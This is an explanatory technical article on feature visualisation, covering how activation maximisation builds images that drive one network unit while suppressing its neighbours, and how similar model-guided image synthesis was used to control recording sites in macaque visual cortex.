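# Synthesising inputs that drive one neural network unit while suppressing others in the same layer

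## Why does an input built for one unit also activate its neighbours?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new set of numbers by combining those from the previous layer, using weights set during training. A unit is one scalar output of a layer, and its activation is the value it takes for a given input. In some layers a unit is a single neuron. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image, producing a map of values (a channel) for each filter, and the average over that map can be treated as a unit. CaffeNet, an image classifier used in several examples below, has eight layers. Its last layer has 1,000 units, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Training increases the activation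 of the "bell pepper" unit when the photograph shows a bell pepper. Nobody chooses meanings for the units in earlier layers in advance, so researchers have to find out what those units respond to.

To find out what cells in the visual cortex respond to, the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat in the 1950s while recording from its brain. They found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. A similar method for a neural network is to run a large collection of photographs through it and keep the ones that activate a unit most. But *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The alternative is to build an image from scratch so that it contains only what raises the unit's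 activation.

A picture built to activate one unit usually activates similar units in the same layer as well. Researchers have therefore tried to build inputs that activate one unit while suppressing the others, both in artificial networks and, using electrodes, in the visual cortex of monkeys. These attempts sometimes fail, but failure alone does not prove that the unit has no content of its own, nor does success alone prove that it has.

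### Building an input by gradient ascent

The basic method is activation maximisation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed it as an optimisation problem over inputs:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, treated as a long list of pixel values, $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $x^*$ is the image for which that activation is greatest. Nobody can try every image, so the search climbs. It starts from random pixels and computes the gradient, which gives for each pixel how much the activation would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Then it moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

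$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a_i(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The number $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step. The search repeats this step until the activation stops rising or a fixed number of steps has passed. Activation maximisation uses the same calculus as training a network, but it changes the image instead of the weights.

Erhan and colleagues also fixed the image's norm (its overall size) by rescaling it after every step, because otherwise the activation of many units would keep rising as the pixel values grew. They used small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern. This was no longer true with 20 × 20 pixel patches, so for larger inputs $x^*$ is best treated as a local maximum that may not be the highest.

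The method is old for the field but still in daily use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies the same two equations to hidden channels and to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

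### Noise, and what an image prior does about it

The unmodified search produces poor pictures. For CaffeNet's bell pepper unit, it ends in fine-grained speckle that no person would recognise as a bell pepper, although the unit is highly active and the network classifies the image as one. Natural photographs fill very little of the vast space of possible images, so following the gradient to increase the activation nearly always leads away from them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization* (2017), suspect that part of the speckle comes from layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the speckle.

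The remedy is an image prior, a constraint or penalty that keeps the synthesised image smooth or natural-looking. As a penalty it enters the formula directly:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big( a_i(x) - R(x) \big)$$

A common choice for $R$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels. It penalises speckle heavily and a flat patch with a sharp edge only lightly. Jitter works without a penalty term. Before each step, the program shifts the image by a small random amount, so a pattern persists only if it activates the unit wherever it lands.

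A generator network is a much stronger prior. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, took a network $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and searched over codes $h$ instead of pixels:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big( a_i(G(h)) - R(h) \big)$$

Every candidate is now an image that $G$ can draw, and the results look almost like photographs. However, $G$ might be supplying most of what we see, and the unit very little. To check, the team trained classifiers on 1,000 ordinary classes plus 1,000 altered ones, whose photographs they had blurred, recoloured, or cut into quarters and rearranged. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes showed the same alterations. This is good evidence that $G$ does not make everything look like an ordinary photograph, but weaker evidence about small details,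 which are often all that separates two similar units.

The tension has not gone away. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that existing methods give either images that activate the unit but look unnatural, or natural images that activate it too weakly to be informative. Their proposal is to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a_i(x)}$$

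where $p(x)$ is the probability of $x$ among natural images and $\beta$ sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. They test it on features of the vision model DINOv3. Like every formula so far, this one contains the target unit and no other.

### Hartebeest and impala

ImageNet has separate classes for the hartebeest and the impala, two African antelopes that look alike. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that an image that maximises the hartebeest unit is therefore likely to activate the impala unit strongly too. More generally, they write, other units in the layer can even end up more active than the target. The image may then fail to show what is distinctive about the target unit.

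The example comes from the 2016 generator-network paper, where the evidence is somewhat weaker than the later retelling suggests. Looking through the images for all 1,000 output units, Nguyen and colleagues noticed many near-identical pairs, among them hartebeest and impala, and baboon and macaque. They compared the synthetic images with the training photographs that activated each unit most, and put an activation score under each picture. The impala had longer horns and yellower skin than the hartebeest in both kinds of picture, while the Indian and African elephants looked almost the same in both. The resemblance is therefore already present in the photographs. The figure shows that the pictures look alike, but its caption doesn't report how strongly the hartebeest image activates the impala unit. It is a very plausible inference from the resemblance that the second unit's activation rises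 with the first's.

A better-documented case of a rival overtaking the target is the "grocery store" unit. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) built several images for it, starting each search from an average of similar training photographs and using total variation and jitter as priors. For two of these images, the network's top label was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Many grocery-store photographs show rows of fruit, which makes this less surprising. They expect that a search without any prior would have made "grocery store" the top label, though they report no such run. If they are right, the prior partly explains why the fruit units came out ahead, because it confines the search to natural-looking images, and those that show fruit activate the fruit units.

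A small step $\epsilon g_i$ along the gradient $g_i$ of unit $i$ changes the activation of another unit $j$ by about $\epsilon\, g_i \cdot g_j$, where the dot product multiplies the two units' gradients pixel by pixel and adds up the results. If brightening the same pixels raises both units, the product is positive, so unit $j$ goes up as well, and the objective does not penalise this.

A toy example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an image has just three properties, antelope body shape $c$, short horns $s$ and long horns $l$, and that the hartebeest unit computes $3c + s$ and the impala unit $3c + l$. For linear units like these, the best input of a given size is proportional to the weights, so the best input of size 1 for the hartebeest unit is $(c, s, l) = (0.95, 0.32, 0)$. This input gives the hartebeest unit an activation of 3.16 and the impala unit 2.85, which is 90% as high,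 even though the image has no long horns. If the impala unit were slightly more sensitive to body shape and computed $4c + l$, the same image would give it an activation of 3.79, higher than the target's. The optimised image consists mostly of body shape because that contributes most to the target's activation, although it doesn't help tell the two animals apart.

Hidden layers have no class names to warn anyone that two units are close relatives, so there one has to measure. Erhan and colleagues already did so in 2009: they fed each unit's optimal pattern back into the network and recorded the other units of the layer, rescaling the readings so that units which respond to nearly everything would not dominate. The patterns turned out to be mostly specific to their own units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*,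 got a less comfortable result with convolutional networks. Their measure is the share of units in the layer that respond more strongly than the target to the target's own image:

$$RS(i) = \frac{\text{number of units } j \text{ with } a_j(x_i^*) > a_i(x_i^*)}{\text{number of units in the layer}}$$

Chen and colleagues report that many units activate more strongly than the target on an image optimised for it. They studied a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the early layers, the share of units that outranked the target was highest for targets that looked most class-specific. In the fully connected layer just before the classifier, the share was mostly zero, but the images used for that measurement came from a modified objective that also suppresses the rest of the layer.

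These two results conflict less than they seem to, because raw activations in a hidden layer have no common scale. A unit whose values ordinarily run up to 50 will outrank one that never exceeds 5 on almost any image, including the one synthesised for the weaker unit. The 2009 test removes this effect by rescaling activations, but the 2018 measure does not, so a large $RS$ may reflect either similar content or a neighbour whose activations are usually large.

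### What a labeller needs, and three questions to keep apart

This matters most to someone who has to describe in words what a unit responds to. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses synthesised images as a step towards explaining a classifier's decisions in text. Given the hartebeest image, a labeller would write something like "brown antelope". That label is true, but it fits the impala unit equally well, so it would not help anyone predict which of the two responds more to a new photograph. Hidden units are even harder to label. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), people recognised objects in 71.2% of the synthesised images for the output units of AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, but fewer than 5% of the units in two of its hidden layers had images that people could interpret consistently.

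How alike two units are needs a number, and the usual one is their response correlation: how closely their activations rise and fall together over a stated set of inputs. With means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ taken over that set,

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{mean of } (a_i - \mu_i)(a_j - \mu_j)}{\sigma_i \sigma_j}$$

The correlation between two units' activations ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive linear relation. It depends heavily on the set of images used to measure it. Over all of ImageNet, the hartebeest and impala units would presumably correlate strongly, because both are low for teapots and lorries and high for antelopes. Over antelope photographs alone, the correlation could be much smaller. We also can't use a correlation measured on photographs to determine how the units behave on a synthetic image that resembles none of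 them.

People who ask whether a unit "can be isolated" may have any of three things in mind, and the toy antelopes keep them apart.

The target can be the most active unit while another unit is nearly as active. With the equal body weights, ordinary activation maximisation drives the target to 3.16 and the impala unit to 2.85.

Whether the target can be active while the other units stay below their own limits depends on where those limits are set and which images are permitted. An image with short horns and nothing else, $(0, 1, 0)$, puts the hartebeest unit at 1 and the impala unit at 0. This separates the target from the impala unit, but at less than a third of the activation the target could reach. A prior that allows only whole animals would rule that image out.

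Whether the target unit conveys information that the others do not depends on the set of inputs. Suppose the horns are out of the frame in every photograph in a collection, so that $s$ and $l$ are always zero. Both units then equal $3c$, their correlation is exactly 1, and the hartebeest unit adds no information to what the impala unit already gives. Yet the picture of bare short horns, which is outside that collection, still separates the two units perfectly.

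## How well has one site been controlled apart from its neighbours in visual cortex?

The antelope units in the toy example are short formulas, so anyone can work out which image separates them, but there is no such formula for a cell in a monkey's brain. An electrode can record how strongly the cell fires when an image appears, but the recording gives no gradient to show which pixels to change. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, therefore fitted an artificial network to the recordings, ran the gradient search on that network, and showed the resulting images to the monkeys. Images built to drive a single recording site usually drove it harder than any natural image in the experiment had. Attempts to drive one site while keeping its neighbours quiet only partly worked, because the neighbours became less active but did not fall silent.

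The recordings came from V4, an area in the middle of the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas that primates use to recognise objects. Each electrode picks up electrical spikes from one or more neurons near its tip, so its firing rate describes a site and not necessarily a single neuron.

### Fitting a network to the recordings

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2018) had already described the procedure in a conference paper, *Neural Population Control via Deep ANN Image Synthesis*. They placed a grid of 96 electrodes in V4 in each of two macaques and kept the 75 sites that responded reliably, 50 in one animal and 25 in the other. While a monkey looked at a small dot, images from a set of 640 appeared for 100 milliseconds each, separated by 100 milliseconds of grey screen. Each image showed a computer-rendered object at a random angle on top of an unrelated photograph.

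The researchers then ran AlexNet on the same images, with its weights fixed, and took the activations of its third convolutional layer, which they had previously found to be a good predictor of V4 responses. For each site they looked for a weighted sum of those activations that matched the recorded firing rates:

$$\hat{y}_s(x) = \sum_k w_{sk}\, f_k(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the $k$-th activation in the AlexNet layer, $w_{sk}$ is its weight for site $s$, and $\hat{y}_s(x)$ is the predicted response of that site to image $x$. The actual fit first compressed the layer's activations into fewer variables, and a later refinement used an existing method to separate where in the image a site is sensitive from what it is sensitive to. The result is an artificial network with one output for each recorded site. The gradient of each output with respect to the pixels can be computed, so activation maximisation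 works on these outputs as it does on CaffeNet's bell pepper unit.

Each search started from random pixels and ran for 700 steps. The monkeys saw the finished images on later days, and by then an electrode might have shifted and begun to pick up different cells. The researchers therefore showed the same 25 pictures every day and dropped any site whose responses to them correlated at less than 0.8 between days.

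An attempt can therefore fail at two points. The search may find no image that works on the predictive model, which leaves nothing to show the monkey, or it may find an image that works on the model but not in the brain.

### Driving one site with no regard for the others

The simpler task, which Bashivan and colleagues call "stretch", is to raise the target site's response as far as possible, regardless of how other sites respond. In the 2019 experiments, synthesised images drove 40 of 59 sites beyond their strongest response to any natural image, and the median gain over the best natural image was 39%. The conference paper reported similar proportions, 29 of 45 sites in one monkey and 12 of 17 in the other.

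The claim "beyond any natural image" is based on a comparison with only 640 composite pictures. A million photographs would probably include one that drives a site harder than any of these, so 39% likely overstates the advantage over natural images in general. The result is still good evidence that a gradient computed in AlexNet can guide the search for images that drive a cell in a monkey. Five searches for the same site, each starting from different noise, produced similar images, while searches for different sites produced different-looking images, even when the sites respond to the same part of the visual field.

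### Driving one site and quietening the rest

The harder task was to put the recorded population into a one-hot state, in which one site is highly active and all the others are low. "Low" meant different things in the two papers. In 2018 the goal was to clamp the off-target sites, or hold them at their predicted response to the random noise from which the search began. In 2019 the goal was to suppress their activity as far as possible.

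Clamping is stricter in one way, because a neighbour's response counts as an error whether it falls below the reference value or rises above it. It is more lenient in another, because a clamped site can keep firing as much as it does for noise. The two sets of results therefore measure different things.

In 2019 Bashivan and colleagues ran 33 one-hot tests. The synthesised images improved on natural images by a median of 57% in their control score, and the improvement was statistically significant in 25 tests.

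The control score compares the target's activity with that of the other recorded sites, so it rises when the target's activity rises or the others' activity falls. A gain of 57% therefore doesn't mean that the neighbours were 57% quieter or close to silent. If the score were simply the target's response divided by the neighbours' average response, and the best natural image put the target at 1 and the neighbours at 0.8, that image would score 1.25. A gain of 57% would bring the score to 1.96, which another image could reach by leaving the target at 1 and lowering the neighbours to 0.51, about half the target's activity. In the real recordings, too, the off-target sites became less active but not silent.

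A stimulus can also score well mainly because of where its pattern falls. Every site in V4 has a receptive field, the region of the visual field in which a stimulus can affect it. If two sites have receptive fields in different places, a pattern in one and blank grey in the other will activate only the first site, even if both sites respond to exactly the same shapes. To control for this, the researchers looked at sites whose receptive fields overlap. The median gain there was 40%, so position accounts for some of the overall result but not most of it.

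They also compared the synthesised images with curved shapes, a traditional kind of stimulus for V4, placed inside the shared receptive field. The gain over these shapes was 112%. This is larger than the gain over natural images, probably because curved shapes are worse at singling out a site. It doesn't mean that control was better in this test. The comparison is still evidence that a neuroscientist with a good set of hand-made shapes couldn't have done as well without a network.

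### What selectivity cost

The conference paper gives a better measure of what the experimenters gave up by requiring quiet neighbours, because it counts failed searches. A search failed if it found no image that the model predicted would raise the target's response above its response to noise, a threshold far below the natural maximum. The last column of this table excludes failed searches and is calculated from Bashivan and colleagues' counts.

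| Monkey and task | Search found no image | Target passed its natural maximum | The same, among sites that had an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, target only | 2 of 45 (4%) | 29 of 45 (64%) | 67% |
| M, others clamped | 16 of 45 (35%) | 14 of 45 (31%) | 48% |
| N, target only | 1 of 17 (6%) | 12 of 17 (70%) | 75% |
| N, others clamped | 5 of 17 (29%) | 5 of 17 (29%) | 42% |

When the search also had to suppress the neighbouring sites, it failed to find an image about a third of the time, against about one time in twenty without that condition. The images it did find were less likely to push the target site past its natural maximum. Even so, these "one-hot" images drove 14 sites in one monkey and 5 in the other past that maximum. For the two target sites whose recordings the paper plots, off-target activity was lower under the one-hot images than under the "stretch" images, which were designed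 only to drive the target.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the one-hot task. For the single-site task, the researchers ran five searches per site from different noise and counted a site as a success if any of the five images worked. They ran the one-hot search only once per site, so some of the 21 searches that found nothing might have succeeded with five attempts. Failed searches were also never tested on the monkey, so the failure rate reflects the predictive model and the search procedure, and is evidence about the brain only to the extent that the model is accurate.

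### How far the predictive model can be trusted

The 2019 model accounted for 89% of the explainable variance in the sites' responses to natural images, but only 54% for the images synthesised with it. Explainable variance is the part of the variation in a site's responses that recurs when the same image is shown again, as opposed to noise that no model could predict.

Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers fitted the weights on pictures of objects and the synthesised images are abstract patterns. The search adds to the drop because it picks images with extreme predictions, some of which will be extreme because they are wrong.

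Using a better network than AlexNet does not solve the problem. Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, reanalysed the V4 recordings, which by then covered three macaques, and fitted predictive models using 38 different networks. With ResNet-50, a deeper and more modern image classifier, predictions correlated above 0.6 with the recorded responses to natural images at 85% of sites. For synthesised images, this was true at only 38% of sites, and at another 40% the correlation was below 0.4. Fitting the weights on the synthesised images instead improved predictions for those images but made the model almost useless for natural ones. So the network's activations hold enough information to predict either kind of response, but Ren and Bashivan found no single set of weights that predicts both.

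Adversarially robust networks are trained to keep giving the right answer when someone alters an image slightly to fool them. The study's most useful positive finding was that predictive models built on these networks often did substantially better on synthesised images, although more robustness did not reliably bring more improvement.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested the same idea by trying to control cells instead of only predicting them. They recorded from face-responsive patches of inferior temporal cortex (IT), the highest stage of the ventral stream. They fitted two models, one on a standard ResNet-50 and one on a robust version, which predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. For five reliable sites, they altered each of ten photographs in eleven graded steps meant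 to move the site's firing from well below its starting level to well above it. The intended and recorded levels correlated at 0.855 on average with the robust model and 0.470 with the standard model. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308.

This qualifies the prediction in the 2019 paper's abstract that more accurate models would give more accurate control. Prince and colleagues could not have used accuracy on natural photographs to choose between their two models. Five sites per animal is a small sample, but the difference is large and appeared in both monkeys. However, the experiment had no off-target condition. Each series of images targeted one site, with no constraint on how the others responded.

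Work by Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, one of the three researchers on the V4 experiments, suggests where the wrong predictions might come from. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that they reversed the usual test and tried to predict activations inside artificial networks from recorded neurons. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' features. Between the brains of two monkeys, prediction worked in both directions. A gradient search can use any feature in the network, including those with no counterpart in the brain, and changing an image along such a feature may change the predicted response a lot but the cell's actual response very little. Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports that greater model capacity improved prediction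 of the neurons but worsened prediction in the reverse direction, so using bigger networks may not help.

Technology Networks' *Miniaturized AI Model Recreates the Primate Visual System* describes one of the newer models of V4, which beat competing models by more than 30% at predicting responses in macaque visual cortex. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues built the model and then compressed it to about a thousandth of its size. It would be a good candidate for repeating the one-hot experiment, provided that someone first runs the kind of control test that separated the two ResNets.

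These errors matter more for one-hot control than for driving a single site, because one-hot control requires the model to predict every recorded site accurately at once. Stretching one site requires only a rough prediction for that site, since any large increase will do. If a neighbour stays active during one-hot control, the two sites may respond to the same things, or the model may have mispredicted the neighbour, and the 57% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

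### Small changes to photographs in inferior temporal cortex

DiCarlo's laboratory at MIT returned to the problem in a June 2025 preprint, this time in IT. The searches now began from an ordinary photograph instead of noise, and altered its pixels, usually so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The aim was to shift the activity of the recorded sites from their response to the original photograph in a direction the experimenters had chosen. A direction could involve one site alone or a combination, such as raising the activity of three particular sites together while keeping the rest unchanged.

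The recordings came from three macaques with two or three electrode grids each. After discarding unreliable sites, the team worked with populations of about ten sites at a time. They fitted the predictive model using a robust ResNet-50 and each monkey's responses to 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, each shown twice. The first V4 experiments used 640 images. The search then ran for about 5,000 steps per image, with an off-target budget that limited how much change it could cause in directions other than the chosen one. Finally, the monkeys saw the original and altered photographs in random order, typically 40 times each.

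The team measured the shifts in standard deviations of each site's response over about 50 natural images. Four standard deviations cover about 95% of a site's ordinary range, from its weakest response to its strongest. For three example targets, the intended shifts, to be produced by small changes to a photograph, were 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first is larger than the ordinary range, and the other two come close to it.

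The unintended changes were also considerable. For single images, the intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the unintended one, averaged over animals, photographs and targets. At that ratio, an intended shift of 3 standard deviations comes with an unintended one of about 1.15. The budgets had limited the unintended shift to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the shift in the brain was at least twice what the model predicted.

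Even this ratio understates the unintended change, because it measures that change as a kind of average over all the other directions (a root mean square), not as their total. With ten sites there are nine other directions, and the total is three times the average. At 2.6 to 1, the population therefore moved about 1.15 times as far in the unintended directions combined as in the intended one. No single neighbour need have changed much, but the overall result was far from a change in one site alone.

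When the researchers averaged the responses over several photographs with the same target, the ratio improved to 4.9 to 1, because the intended shift is the same for every photograph while the side effects vary and partly cancel. They point out that a brain area which sums its input over one or two seconds might in effect receive this cleaner signal, which could matter a great deal for medical use. But 2.6 to 1 is the relevant ratio for whether one image can change the response of one site alone, because a neighbour whose response rises for one photograph and falls for the next has been affected both times.

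The team also made the recorded changes form the MIT logo, drawn as a grid of high and low activity. They photographed twelve scenes with a smartphone, cut eight crops from each, and showed them in quick succession to imitate the way eyes jump around a scene. The logo was recognisable in the recordings, and the typical intended shift was 2.9 standard deviations, against 3.2 under laboratory conditions. The population had six dimensions, and the logo's eleven columns are separate targets recorded in separate sequences, so the picture does not show dozens of sites being controlled at once.

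Several choices in the design favour good results. For the tests aimed at single sites, the researchers chose sites partly for their low correlations with one another, which excluded some of the hardest cases. In three of the four experiments on combinations of sites, eight of the ten directions were the ones the model predicted would be easiest to reach, and two were the hardest. Only the fourth experiment sampled from the whole range. The main figures also use rescaled coordinates with the correlations between sites removed, so moving along one axis can mean changing the activity of a mixture of sites. The team reached much the same conclusions when they analysed the data site by site, without this step.

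The recorded sites were also not always single neurons. The abstract of the V4 paper describes control "at neuron-level resolution", but the 2018 conference paper states that each of its electrodes may have picked up several neurons, and the IT sites generally did. A site with little overall response may therefore include one neuron that fired more and another that fired less. None of these experiments measured how the images affected neurons between the electrodes, and IT has roughly ten million neurons.

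### Model error or shared tuning?

The IT experiments allow a first estimate of how much of the leakage is due to the model. In the predictive models, the best achievable ratio was somewhere below 10 to 1, because correlated sites cannot be controlled entirely independently. The ratio measured in the monkeys was 2.6 to 1. The correlations in the model do not explain this gap of up to a factor of four.

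The team investigated one possible cause with a simulated monkey. They treated units from the ResNet that underlies the predictive model as if they were recorded sites, fitted a predictive model to them in the usual way, and tested the images it produced. Because the simulated brain and the model used the same network, only the fitted weights could be wrong. Even with a fitting set on the scale of ImageNet, the measured ratio was five times lower than the predicted one. Errors in the weights alone can therefore cause a gap as large as the one in the monkeys. This doesn't prove that they did, because a real brain also differs from the network in other ways, but it is a strong reason not to treat a neighbour's residual activity as proof that the neighbour shares the target's content.

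Other evidence suggests that much of the tuning is shared. Karantzas and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used predictive models of macaque V1 (the first visual area of the cortex) and V4 to build two images for each neuron, one that should excite it most and one that should excite it least. They found that the features that strongly or weakly activate one neuron are likely to change the activity of others in the same area. An image built around the feature that most excites the target neuron will therefore tend to change its neighbours' activity too, though it won't always increase it. If that feature suppresses a particular neighbour, the overlap makes the pair easier to separate.

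One way to find out how much each cause contributes is to leave out the predictive model. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* describes a search that used recorded firing rates instead. A generator network produced a batch of images, the monkey saw them, and an optimiser used the firing rate of one chosen unit in V1, V4 or posterior IT as the score for choosing the next batch. The score included only the chosen unit, but one could subtract the neighbours' firing rates from it. Any activity that remained in the neighbours could then not come from a model's mistaken prediction. The search would be far slower than one using a model. Each image took 250 milliseconds including the pause, so an hour allows at most 14,400 presentations. Because the responses are noisy and there is no gradient, a search that failed after an afternoon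 might only have needed more time.

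## How is "one unit high, the others low" written as an objective?

Images can be scored by the target unit's response minus its neighbours' responses, but which images score highest depends on two choices. The first is whether to subtract the neighbours' average response or only that of the most active neighbour. The second is whether to treat a neighbour's drop below its usual level as a success or as a disturbance.

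In a hypothetical layer of three units, image A gives the target an activation of 6 and the other two units 5 and 1. Image B gives the target 3 and the others 0. A scores higher under raw activation maximisation, although one of the other units is nearly as active as the target. The table gives both images' scores under the objectives explained below.

| Objective | Image A (6, 5, 1) | Image B (3, 0, 0) | Higher score |
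|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 6 | 3 | A |
| Target minus mean of the others | 3 | 3 | tie |
| Target minus strongest rival | 1 | 3 | B |
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.91 | B |
| Log-softmax | −0.32 | −0.09 | B |
| Target, minus 10 for each point by which a rival exceeds 1 | −34 | 3 | B |

In the formulas, $t$ is the target unit, $j$ is any unit in the layer, $n$ is the number of units, and $g_j$ is the gradient of unit $j$'s activation with respect to the pixels.

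### Subtracting the other units

The mean difference is

$$a_t - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq t} a_j$$

Images A and B get the same score because the average doesn't reflect that nearly all the off-target activity in A comes from one unit. This problem gets worse in larger layers. Among 4,096 units, one off-target unit could rise from 0 to 100 and lower the score by only 0.02. The gradient is $g_t$ minus the average of the other gradients, so it also gives a silent unit the same weight as a highly active one. Much of each step may therefore go into suppressing units whose activation is already low.

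Subtracting only the strongest rival avoids this:

$$a_t - \max_{j \neq t} a_j$$

The result is positive exactly when the target is the most active unit in the layer. It depends only on the target and its strongest rival, so activations of (6, 5, 5) score the same as A's (6, 5, 1). The gradient is $g_t$ minus the gradient of the currently strongest rival. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses the same kind of difference in adversarial attacks, which alter a photograph slightly until a classifier mislabels it, and notes that the strongest rival can change during the search. A step that lowers the impala unit may raise the unit for another antelope, and the next step must then lower that unit, perhaps undoing part of the first step.

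The attacker's task is easier, because only one wrong class needs to score above the correct one. One attack in the paper therefore tries each class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works. A selective search has to find a single image that puts the target above every rival, so it is not enough to beat the impala unit with one image and the gazelle unit with another.

With a single rival, the mean and the maximum are the same. Nguyen and colleagues suggest raising the impala unit while lowering the hartebeest unit to study how a network distinguishes these two similar animals. With the toy antelopes, and the hartebeest as the target, the difference is $(3c + s) - (3c + l) = s - l$. Body shape cancels out, so if properties can't be negative, the best image of size 1 shows only short horns and leaves the impala unit at 0.

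Halving the penalty weight brings the body back into the image. The objective becomes $1.5c + s - 0.5l$, and its best image gives activations of 3.05 for the target and 2.50 for the impala unit. An experimenter who reports only that the objective "penalised the rival" therefore omits the penalty weight, which can determine what the image shows.

### Softmax and its logarithm

Softmax turns the activations of a layer into positive numbers that add up to 1:

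$$s_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Classifiers apply softmax to their last layer to obtain a probability for each class. Nguyen and colleagues propose maximising the softmax value of a target unit, or its logarithm, to make that unit the most active in its layer, whichever layer that is. Softmax exponentiates each activation, so strongly active rivals add much more to the sum than weakly active ones. In image A, the rival at 5 adds 148 and the rival at 1 adds less than 3.

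Softmax depends only on the differences between activations. Subtracting 3 from every unit in image B gives (0, −3, −3), which still scores 0.91 although the target's activation is zero. A search can therefore raise the score without raising the target, and *Feature Visualization* points out that lowering the alternatives is often the easiest way to do it. For this reason, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) recommends the raw activation for ordinary visualisation. Many hidden layers replace negative values with zero, which limits the problem because only the target can improve the score once all the other units are at zero.

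The logarithm of softmax is

$$\log s_t = a_t - \log \sum_j e^{a_j}$$

The gradient of the first term is $g_t$. For the second term, the derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument, times the derivative of the argument:

$$\nabla \log \sum_j e^{a_j} = \frac{\sum_j e^{a_j} g_j}{\sum_k e^{a_k}} = \sum_j s_j\, g_j$$

so that

$$\nabla \log s_t = g_t - \sum_j s_j\, g_j$$

The penalty's gradient is the sum of the units' gradients, each weighted by that unit's softmax value. For image A, the softmax values are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. Because the penalty includes the target, the objective's gradient is $0.27\,g_t - 0.27\,g_2 - 0.005\,g_3$. The rival at 5 gets about 55 times the weight of the rival at 1, whereas the mean difference would weight them equally.

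Collecting the target's terms shows how log-softmax relates to the two subtractions:

$$\nabla \log s_t = (1 - s_t)\Big(g_t - \sum_{j \neq t} w_j\, g_j\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{k \neq t} e^{a_k}}$$

The weights $w_j$ add up to 1, so the search subtracts a weighted average of the rivals' gradients. Equal weights would give the mean difference, and putting all the weight on one unit would give the strongest-rival difference. The factor $1 - s_t$ shrinks the gradient as the target's lead grows. When $s_t$ is 0.99, the gradient is a hundredth of what it would be without this factor. The search therefore slows down once the target leads by a few points, which makes log-softmax a poor way to find out how high a target can go.

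Plain softmax has a further problem. Its gradient is

$$\nabla s_t = s_t\Big(g_t - \sum_j s_j\, g_j\Big)$$

which is the log-softmax gradient multiplied by $s_t$. On random noise, where 1,000 class units might be about equally active, $s_t$ is 0.001, and every step is a thousand times shorter than with the logarithm. If one rival is 10 points above the target, $s_t$ is below 0.00005. The search moves least when the target is furthest behind. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) suggests that this, and not the presence of the other units in the formula, may explain why earlier researchers got poor pictures from softmax.

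That explanation is probably incomplete. At any image, the two gradients point in the same direction, so an optimiser that rescales every gradient to a standard length would take the same steps with either. This may be why *Feature Visualization* reports no apparent benefit from the logarithmic form. Adding an image prior makes the two differ, because with plain softmax a tiny $s_t$ shrinks the unit's contribution to the gradient but not the prior's. If the prior is a smoothness penalty, the early steps with plain softmax would mostly smooth the noise.

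*Plug & Play Generative Networks* also gives a theoretical reason for the logarithm. Suppose one wants to draw images from the joint distribution of images and classes, $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each step of the search becomes

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(y = t \mid x_k) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x_k) + \text{noise}$$

The first gradient is the log-softmax gradient, the second pulls the search towards natural-looking images, and the noise keeps it from returning the same picture every time. The derivation gives both gradients the same step size, but *Plug & Play Generative Networks* uses separate step sizes so that the experimenter can choose how much naturalness to trade for a higher class probability.

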